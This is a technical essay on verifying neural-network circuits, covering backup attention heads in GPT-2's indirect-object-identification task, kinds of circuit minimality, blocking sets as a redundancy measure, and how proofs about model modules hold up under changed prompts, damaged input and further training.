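Hadad and colleagues check a circuit without first explaining how it works. They feed the same input to the full network and to a copy in which every component outside the circuit is held at a fixed value, zero in their main experiments. A verifier then treats the pair as one large network and tries to prove that their outputs differ by at most δ for every input in a region.

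If the proof succeeds, it also gives a bound on the intact network. If the circuit's score for the right answer is at least 9 throughout the region and δ is 2, the full network's score must be at least 7, whatever the other components do. But the verifier has to analyze the whole network to prove that the outputs stay close, so proving this is unlikely to take less work than verifying the network directly. A compact proof is meant to avoid some of that work by using the explanation.

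The search begins with the full network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the circuit still passes. Hadad and colleagues compared sampled and verified circuits on MNIST, as described earlier, and also on small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for steering an aircraft on the ground (TaxiNet). A component is a neuron in the MNIST network and an image filter in the others.

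| Network | Components | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, sampled and verified | Average search time, sampled and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 s and 50 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 s and 17 min |
| MNIST | 34 | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 s and 10 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 3 min |

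Every verified circuit held throughout its region. The verified circuits had only a few more components than the sampled ones, so a sampled circuit often fails because it lacks a few components. However, the regions were tiny, with each pixel in the MNIST experiment allowed to change by only 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues allowed a change of 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held, and the verified ones grew to an average of 29 of the network's 34 neurons. A circuit that has to match the network over a wide region may therefore need to include most of the network.

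The second test is patching robustness, which distinguished the two heads of the toy network. The verifier varies the complement's values instead of fixing them at zero. Circuits that Hadad and colleagues found with zero or mean ablation passed this test in 33 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the network. They could also search for circuits that always pass, but the CIFAR-10 search took 90 minutes on average and kept about 66 of the 72 filters, because it used a much stricter tolerance.

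### Why a verified circuit can still have a backup

Patching robustness considers a range of values for the complement, but those values come from intact runs, so it does not cover backups. The encoding runs the full network on a nearby input, reads off the outputs of the components outside the circuit, and copies them into the circuit's run. The circuit was present when those components produced their outputs, so a backup among them had no missing component to compensate for.

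This is why circuit {A} passed in the toy network. The proof would be the same if head B always wrote 0, so it shows that A is sufficient but not that A is necessary.

Proving necessity requires a different query. Let K be the set of components to remove. The prover fixes their outputs, lets every other component run normally, and asks the verifier to show that

the score stays below a threshold for every input in the region.

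Any backup now receives the input it would receive after the removal, so the proof covers backups that nobody has identified. With K = {A} and A fixed at 0, the verifier would return s = 1 as a counterexample, because B raises the score to 3. With K = {A, B}, it would prove that the score is always 0. The proof holds only for the chosen region and replacement values.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

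Whether a small circuit is less likely to contain redundant parts depends on what "small" means. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality, using the earlier six-node network. Its nodes output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, which combine to give x₂.

| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | Nodes 1 to 5 |
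| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Nodes 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | Node 1 |

Removing one component at a time can mislead, as in the case of nodes 1, 2 and 3. Nodes 2 and 3 both output x₁ and cancel each other, so removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves node 1, which works by itself. A researcher who tested only single removals would conclude that all three nodes were essential.

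Stronger kinds of minimality take more checks. For a network with 144 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 8 checks. Removing one component at a time, over repeated passes, finds a locally minimal circuit but can take more than 10,000 checks. Even cardinal minimality, the strongest kind, doesn't guarantee a unique circuit, because a network can have several smallest circuits. In the toy network, {A} and {B} are both cardinally minimal under zero ablation.

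### When adding a component can break a circuit

If the test for a working circuit is monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass after any component is added, the search reliably produces a subset-minimal circuit in a single pass through the components. The six-node network violates this condition because node 1 passes alone but nodes 1 and 2 together do not.

Hadad and colleagues argue that monotonicity always holds under two conditions. First, the circuit must match the network for all inputs in one region, with the components outside the circuit set to any values from a region at least as large. Second, any mixture of component values from different inputs must itself occur on some input.

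The original proof already allowed for every value the new component could have while it was outside the circuit. Once the component joins, it takes one of those values, so the proof already covers the result.

Redundancy makes the condition about mixtures hard to meet, because the condition requires components to vary independently and components that carry the same information vary together. For example, if two heads both write 3 × s, where s is 0 or 1, their outputs are both 0 or both 3, never one 0 and one 3.

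The argument also has a gap for networks with skip connections, which let a component read the input directly as well as through other components. The published proof assumes that the circuit's components keep their intact values when the complement changes, but in the encoding their values depend on the complement.

For example, let s and t be independent inputs between 0 and 1. P writes 3s to the score. U passes a copy of t, called u, to D and adds nothing to the score. D also reads t directly and writes |u − t| to the score. In the intact network, u equals t, so D writes 0 and the score is 3s. Every mixture of the three components' values occurs on some input, as the condition requires.

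The circuit {P} passes because U and D both take their values from intact runs, where D's value is 0. Adding D to the circuit makes it run on the current t, while U's copy still comes from another input. The copy and the current t disagree, so D adds an error to the score and the larger circuit fails. This can't happen in a network where each layer reads only the layer before it, such as the MNIST network on which Hadad and colleagues tested minimality. Transformers have skip connections throughout, so a prover would have to establish monotonicity in another way.

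### Blocking sets as a measure of redundancy

A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks every circuit. Where monotonicity does hold, a group is a blocking set exactly when removing it stops the rest of the network from matching the original. Any two of the earlier heads P, Q and R form a working circuit, and any two also form a blocking set, because the remaining head is not enough on its own.

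A set "hits" a collection of groups if it contains at least one member of each. Hadad and colleagues prove two facts about the smallest such sets:

- The smallest set that hits every blocking set is a smallest working circuit.
- The smallest set that hits every working circuit is a smallest blocking set.

The size of the smallest blocking set is therefore a natural measure of redundancy. A size of 1 means some single component is necessary, while a size of 4 means the behavior survives the loss of any three components. For the toy network the size is 2, and adding head C, the second backup, raises it to 3. Backups can affect this number because all components outside the blocking set run normally during the test.

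The method searches for blocking sets in order of size, then computes the smallest set that includes at least one member of each blocking set found. The size of that smallest set is a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 MNIST inputs and stopped at blocking sets of three neurons. Even so, each input took thousands of verifier calls, which they spread over 14 parallel processes. In some runs, the ordinary search found a circuit of exactly the minimum size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

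Stopping the search at blocking sets of size three is a serious limitation for redundant networks. Suppose four heads can each produce the answer alone. The only blocking set contains all four, so the search finds nothing. The lower limit on circuit size is then 0, which is true but useless, and someone looking for components to delete learns only that they must delete more than three.

In the IOI task, the three name movers and their eight documented backups total 11 heads. If a developer had to remove all 11 to stop the model from copying the name, a search over sets of up to three heads could not find the full set. GPT-2 small has about 500,000 sets of up to three heads, but about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of exactly 11. At one millisecond per set, checking every set of 11 would take about 300,000 years. A smaller blocking set may exist among the heads that tell the name movers where to attend, but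 the search would find it only if it had three heads or fewer.

These sets call for caution for two more reasons. First, the replacement values in the MNIST experiment came from inputs almost identical to the original, so a "removed" neuron often kept nearly the same value. A group may fail to block because the test barely changed it, even if the network has no backup for it. Second, a blocking set only pushes the output outside the tolerance δ, which was 2 logits, so the network could still give the right answer. A developer who wants to prove that a behavior is gone needs a bound on the behavior itself, as in the query that fixes the components in K.

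### How far the proofs are from language models

The networks in these proofs are very small. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, and the four image networks have at most 72 components each. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, exact verification of networks with ReLU activations is NP-complete, so the worst-case time of known methods grows exponentially. Approximate methods take less time but may return "unknown". They also need a lot of memory. For one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, the weights take about 4 gigabytes before the verifier stores any of its own calculations.

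For text, defining the set of inputs is also a problem. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box would, in the worst case, have to check all of them. It argues that practical verification needs a structured set of inputs, such as all sentences that follow a given grammar.

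In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied verification to the two duplicate-token heads in GPT-2's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, letting every number in the tokens' embeddings vary slightly. When each number could vary by up to 0.0005, head 0.10 was guaranteed to keep attending most to the same token on all 60 IOI prompts. The same guarantee held for head 0.1 on only one prompt. The published circuit gives both heads the same label, and inspecting single inputs had missed this difference between them.

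But the variation is far smaller than a change of word. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token, and at 0.002 head 0.10 failed as well. Results for deeper layers also rely on an error term that they estimate from samples and then enlarge as a precaution. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a bound with a sampled term is not a complete proof. For GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the method certified 41 percent of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. The certificates concern where a head attends, so they don't show whether another head could replace it.

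Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical behavior instead of bounding the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from ARC, does this for wide MLPs with random weights, and reaches a given accuracy with much less computation than running the network on random inputs. Such an estimate can avoid assuming that all the errors reinforce each other, but it is not a guaranteed bound. The networks were also untrained, so they had no learned circuits or backups.

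For some narrow tasks, brute force already works on a real language model. With 100 names and 15 IOI templates whose other words stay fixed, there are 148,500 possible sentences, counting each order of two different names separately. Running GPT-2 small on all of them gives its exact accuracy, including the effect of every backup. Running the same sentences again with the name movers removed, or with all 11 heads removed, shows exactly how often the model still gives the right answer. These results would need no explanation of the model and no assumption about uniqueness, but they would cover only those sentences and those replacement values.

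## Drawing module boundaries around redundancy and rechecking them

To combine proofs about parts of a network, a prover has to decide where each part begins and ends. In the IOI task, the three name movers look like a natural module. Suppose an engineer wants to replace them with something simpler, under a contract that requires the replacement to favor "Mary" over "John" by at least 1 logit whenever the sentence repeats "John".

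This contract covers only what the module itself adds to the score. But both negative name movers and six of the eight backups are in later layers than the first two name movers and can read those two heads' output. If the replacement favors "Mary" more strongly than the originals did, the negative heads will suppress the name more and some backups will copy it less. The model's final preference for "Mary" will rise by less than the engineer expects.

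A replacement can also match the original score and still change how later heads behave. A module that wrote only the part of the output that raises the score for "Mary" would meet the contract, but head 10.7 would lose the other signals that McDougall and colleagues found it reads. The engineer could instead require the new module to reproduce the old output almost exactly, in every direction and on every input. That would protect the later heads but leave little room to simplify the module.

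### Why testing the output can't validate a replacement

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried replacement on a large scale. They had a language model write short Python programs that predict, from the text alone, where an attention head will attend. They then replaced the heads' attention patterns with these predictions in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Doing this for a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent on average.

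On question-answering benchmarks, however, deleting the same heads often worked just as well as replacing them with programs. The results were nearly identical until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 small, and about a third in TinyLlama. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a program does what the head it replaced did. Hayes and colleagues think the model barely needs the heads they replaced first, but backups taking over would produce the same result.

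Perplexity was a more sensitive test. In GPT-2 small and Llama, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with the programs did, at every level tested. Programs of the wrong type were much worse than deletion, raising perplexity by more than 1,000 percent by the time 5 to 10 percent of heads had been replaced. An engineer should therefore compare a new module with deletion as well as with the original, because a test that deletion also passes provides no information about the module.

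### Four places to put the contract

| Contract | What a proof would establish | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the name movers and backups together | The group supplies the name, whichever member does the work | The group must include every head that can take over | What happens if someone edits one member |
| On each failure case | The behavior survives, or stops, after each listed failure | The number of cases grows quickly | Failures that are not on the list |
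| On the model's output | The whole model gives the right name | The proof must cover the whole network | How the model does it, and what an edited model would do |
| On an altered network | A network with fewer dependencies meets the contract | Retraining and some loss of performance | Whether the original network meets it |

#### The name movers and backups together

A joint contract could require the three name movers and eight backups to add at least 1.5 logits in total. On the prompts that Gong and colleagues used, the backups alone contributed an average of 1.68 logits with the name movers removed, so the group would still meet this contract on average. The engineer could then replace the whole group without determining which members normally contribute the logits.

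It is hard to decide which heads belong in the group. With the name movers removed, freezing the eight heads that Gong and colleagues selected in their own search reduced the model's performance by 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups, so the published list isn't the best guide to which heads perform the repair. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) suggests that there may be many more candidates. It classifies heads from their weights alone, and in GPT-2 medium it found 31 name-copying heads beyond those already documented. The classification shows that a head can copy names, but it doesn't show whether the head would do so after a particular removal.

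The 11 heads also don't form a closed unit. The negative name movers read what they write, and so do the MLP layers between them, whose output then feeds back into the later heads of the group. The assume-guarantee rule needs a boundary that all the information crosses in one direction. The nearest such boundary in GPT-2 small lies between layers 8 and 9. All the S-inhibition heads come before it, and all the name movers, backups and negative name movers come after it. A contract could then take this form:

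1. If the sentence repeats "John", the residual stream after layer 8 lies in a set G.
2. If the stream lies in G, layers 9 to 11 give "Mary" a higher score than "John".

Any backup in the last three layers is now inside the module, whether or not anyone has identified it. But the module is now large, with 36 heads and three MLP layers, and its input is 768 numbers per token. For a 15-token sentence, G has to describe a set in 11,520 dimensions. That set must be large enough to contain every state the first part can produce, but small enough for the second premise to hold.

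McGrath and colleagues found some encouraging evidence for drawing module boundaries. They describe the layers of their model as loosely coupled, because removing one layer usually affected only a few later ones. But a proof has to bound the weak effects too.

According to *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, the name movers in GPT-2 small also implement many relations besides copying names. In GPT-2 medium, the heads that move names often also map countries to capitals or languages. A replacement that meets the IOI contract could therefore still worsen the model's answers about geography.

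#### A contract for each failure case

Gong and colleagues define a backup relative to a particular removal, and a contract can do the same. It would list the heads that fail, state what they write when they fail, and give a bound on the remaining score. Their measurements show what the first few entries might look like:

| Failure | Average preference for the right name, in logits |
|---|---|
| None | 2.57 |
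| Name movers removed | 2.29 |
| Name movers removed, documented backups frozen | About 1.7 |
| Name movers removed, the search's top eight heads frozen | About 1.4 |

These are sample averages, so a proof would need bounds instead. It would also need many more rows, because eleven heads can fail in 2,048 combinations (including none failing), or 232 if at most three fail at once.

Checking only the largest failures, as one might in a system built for reliability, is unsafe here because losing fewer heads can do more harm. Some heads work against the answer, which is why Vaidyanathan and colleagues did more damage by replacing the outputs of 26 heads than by replacing those of all 144. Each combination of failures therefore needs its own check unless the prover can show that adding failures never helps.

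A list of failure cases suits a developer who plans specific changes, such as pruning the name movers to save computation. A developer who wants to delete a capability can use the same list, but must check that the behavior stops in each case.

#### A contract on the output

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to require only that the model give the right name, regardless of which heads supply it. The proof then covers backups and negative heads as parts of the function. This is usually the best choice for a user who only needs right answers from a fixed model, if the proof is feasible. Knowing the circuit can still shorten the proof.

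The drawback is that no part of the proof can be reused. If an engineer changes one head, the contract on the output still applies to the new model, but the old proof may not apply to any part of that model. With a boundary after layer 8, a change to layer 10 would not affect the premise about the layers before the boundary, so only the premise about the later layers would need a new proof.

#### Altering the network

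A developer can also remove some of the dependence between modules. Normalization is an obvious target because it links every component to almost every later one through a shared scale. For analysis, a researcher can freeze the scale at its value from a run of the intact model. But a deployed model with a deleted head has no such run, so the scale has to come from another source.

Baroni and Schaeffer replaced GPT-2's normalization scale with a constant. They removed the normalization steps one at a time, fine-tuning after each removal, because removing them all at once damaged the model irreparably. This took 300 training steps for GPT-2 small and 800 for GPT-2 XL. Estimating a head's direct effect with a fixed scale gave an error of 49 percent of the average effect in the original GPT-2 small and no error in the altered model.

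The change also made all the altered models overconfident. On the Pile, GPT-2 XL's average loss rose from 2.44 to 130, although its median loss barely changed (1.01 before and 1.09 after). The increase came from a very small number of sequences, which contained tokens absent from the fine-tuning data. Such a change might break a guarantee that covers every input while leaving one about typical text intact.

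Removing normalization also leaves the backup heads and the other nonlinear parts of the network in place. Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a replacement from gradients, was no more accurate in the model without normalization. Baroni and Schaeffer had expected an improvement, and they conclude that other nonlinearities probably cause the errors.

The developer can deal with the backups directly by pruning them, then checking whether the name movers have become necessary and repeating the search in case other heads have taken over. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing the name movers and the documented backups together. The model's predictions on unrelated text shifted by a KL divergence of 0.09, compared with 0.24 when they removed the name movers and eight random heads. So the deletion may do fairly little damage, though an average over unrelated text could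 hide the loss of a rarer skill.

The programs that Hayes and colleagues wrote are a gentler option. They take only the text as input, so a head that uses one can't redirect its attention when an earlier head fails. Giving each backup a program that reproduces its normal attention pattern would keep its usual contribution but remove much of its ability to respond to such failures. Some dependence on earlier heads would remain, because the program replaces only the attention pattern and the information the backup copies could still change.

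In all these cases, the proof applies to the altered network. A developer who wants to rely on it has to deploy that network.

### How engineered redundancy differs

Engineers often add redundancy on purpose and can prove what it achieves. In a common design, three copies of a module compute the same value, and a voter outputs the majority or the median. If at most one copy fails, the other two agree and the output is correct, whatever the faulty copy produces. The guarantee is explicitly limited to one faulty copy, and it assumes that the voter works.

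A probability estimate needs a further assumption. If each copy fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fail is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For p = 0.01, this is about 0.0003, or once in 3,400 uses. If a shared fault, such as a bad power supply, also disables all three copies once in 1,000 uses, the total failure rate rises to about 0.0013, more than four times as high. Adding more copies on the same supply would not bring it below 0.001.

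GPT-2's name-copying heads don't meet most of the conditions this argument depends on. No one specified which failures the heads should tolerate, and models trained without dropout also repair themselves, so self-repair doesn't require training against a chosen set of failures.

The heads aren't independent either. They rely on the same S-inhibition heads for information about which name to avoid. Swapping the outputs of three of those S-inhibition heads, as He and colleagues did, usually changes the answer, even with all the name movers and backups in place. Wang and colleagues also designed sentences that repeat both names to cause errors, and having eleven heads that can copy a name didn't fully prevent them.

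The residual stream adds up what components write to it, with no voter to reject a faulty value. If three copies should each write 3 and one writes 300 by mistake, the sum is 306, though the median would still be 3. Head B in the toy network can't correct an excess either.

A developer could choose the faults in advance and try to train the network to tolerate them. Garg and Beck (2026) did this for faults in the input in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They fine-tuned a small transformer on number sequences with half the positions corrupted. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell to 50 percent when 40 percent of the positions were corrupted. Afterward, it took 90 percent corruption to lower accuracy that far, and accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed (from 99.9 to 99.7 percent). Training with 90 percent corruption, however, reduced accuracy on clean sequences to 60 percent. These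 tolerances were measured, and someone would still have to prove that they hold for every corruption of the chosen kind.

### When the prompts change

A proof about a circuit holds only for the inputs it covers, but people tend to apply the circuit to new inputs without noticing. Redundancy makes this riskier, because two heads that can replace each other on IOI sentences may do different jobs on other text. Wang and colleagues point out that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant modules, and that apparent redundancy is more likely when researchers study only a narrow range of text.

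*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) cites the IOI circuit as an example of a brittle circuit because small changes in syntax break it. On Wang and colleagues' confusing sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their original analysis did not cover. So the circuit description can fail along with the model's answer, and a contract based on it would need new premises for these sentences.

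Other circuits transfer better. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1B chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". They reduced the mechanism to 18 neurons and one attention head (13.7). Replacing this circuit's outputs with averages removed 78 percent of the model's preference for the right verb. The figure was 73 percent on sentences from Wikipedia and between 67 and 86 percent on three other sentence types. But the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb, which was unexpected given the other results.

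Nearly all of the head's effect on agreement passes through a single direction in its output. This is a much narrower interface than the full residual stream, and a contract on it would need to bound only one number. However, head 15.2 carries some of the same information by another route, so the boundary is still incomplete.

A recheck should therefore vary the wording instead of drawing more sentences from the same source. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses 15 wordings of the IOI sentence, each with the names in both orders, for 30 types of prompt. Testing each type separately would reveal a failure on one type even when the average is good.

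### When the input is damaged

Language models often give the right answer even when words in the prompt are missing or misspelled. Garg and Beck call this context restoration. It differs from self-repair because the damage is in the input and every component still works. They studied it in two small transformers without MLP layers, trained only on clean number sequences, and in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the language models' prompts, they deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or inserted irrelevant sentences.

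To trace the recovery, they restored clean activations at some token positions and measured the effect on the answer's score. In the first layer of their 10-layer model, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring undamaged positions had more effect, and near the last layer almost all the effect came from restoring the position that makes the prediction. The language models showed the same general pattern.

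Recovery didn't seem to depend on particular heads. In the 10-layer model, accuracy stayed close to normal after Garg and Beck disabled all eight heads in one layer. However, this result is averaged over which layer they disabled, so the model could still need one particular layer.

Damaged input may break a contract's assumption, and then the proof does not cover it, even if the model recovers and answers correctly. When the 10-layer model recovered, its internal state stayed close to its state on the clean sequence, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, compared with about 0.40 for failures in the final layer. A contract that allowed some distance from the clean state might therefore cover the recovered cases. In the language models, however, cosine similarity often failed to separate successes from failures.

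An operator can at least check whether the assumption holds. A simple classifier that read the language models' early activations detected corrupted prompts almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC between 0.96 and 1.00. Predicting whether the model would fail on a corrupted prompt was harder, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.78. Part of that figure may reflect how badly each prompt was damaged, because the test mixed different levels of corruption. Flagging the riskiest 10 percent of prompts caught between 16 and 33 percent of the failures. Because failures are much harder to predict than corruption is to detect, someone relying on a proof should send prompts that fall outside the contract to another check, even though the model would have answered many of them correctly.

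### When training continues

Further training can move a function to different heads while the model's performance stays stable. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models as they trained on 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance on the IOI task remained stable. Tigges and colleagues suspect that self-repair helps keep performance steady during such changes, but they did not test this.

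They did find that the overall procedure stayed the same. Throughout training, name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70 percent of the effect that all heads had on the answer. But they reselected the heads in each class at every checkpoint. Their result therefore supports a contract that refers to "the heads that copy the name" and uses a fresh search to identify them, but not one that refers to head 4.6.

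Even the roles don't always transfer between models. In GPT-2 small, the copy-suppression heads lower the score of the right name. In the Pythia models they help, because both names already have high scores by that point and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. A prover who reused the GPT-2 contract would get the sign of the heads' contribution wrong.

Yao and colleagues found similar changes in the circuit for verb agreement. Pythia-1B chose the right verb in 99.0 percent of sentence pairs after 2,000 training steps and in 94.8 percent after the full 143,000. At first the circuit relied almost entirely on heads 15.7 and 15.2, but by step 18,000 head 13.7 had become the most important. Neurons that had fed head 15.7 gradually began to feed head 13.7 instead. Yao and colleagues also studied ten training runs of Pythia-410M, and no model in the study had the same three leading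 heads at step 2,000 and at the end. In two of the runs, the number of neurons involved jumped at the same time as the training loss, so an unstable period in training is a good reason to recheck.

Deleted functions can also return. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) pruned the neurons that two small models, DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, used to recognize names of people, places and organizations. Performance collapsed, but retraining quickly restored it. DistilBERT's score was within 0.022 of the original after two epochs (passes through the training data) and matched or exceeded the original after eight. The function had moved to the remaining neurons in earlier layers. A check limited to the pruned location would have missed its return, so a developer who fine-tunes a model after deleting a capability has to test for the behavior itself.

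After an update, a developer with a compact proof can rerun it on the new weights and get another valid bound. If the mechanism has moved, the bound will probably drop, which alerts the developer. A monitor on head 15.7 would give no such warning, because the head would still produce an output after it stopped doing its original job.

Rechecking a circuit by experiment can be practical, depending on the claim. He et al. predicted how many trials each certificate would need, and 89 percent of the successful certificates took a number within the predicted range, so a developer could plan to repeat the trials after each update. But ruling out every pair of heads takes far more trials than certifying one set that works, and the developer would have to repeat them for every new version of the model.
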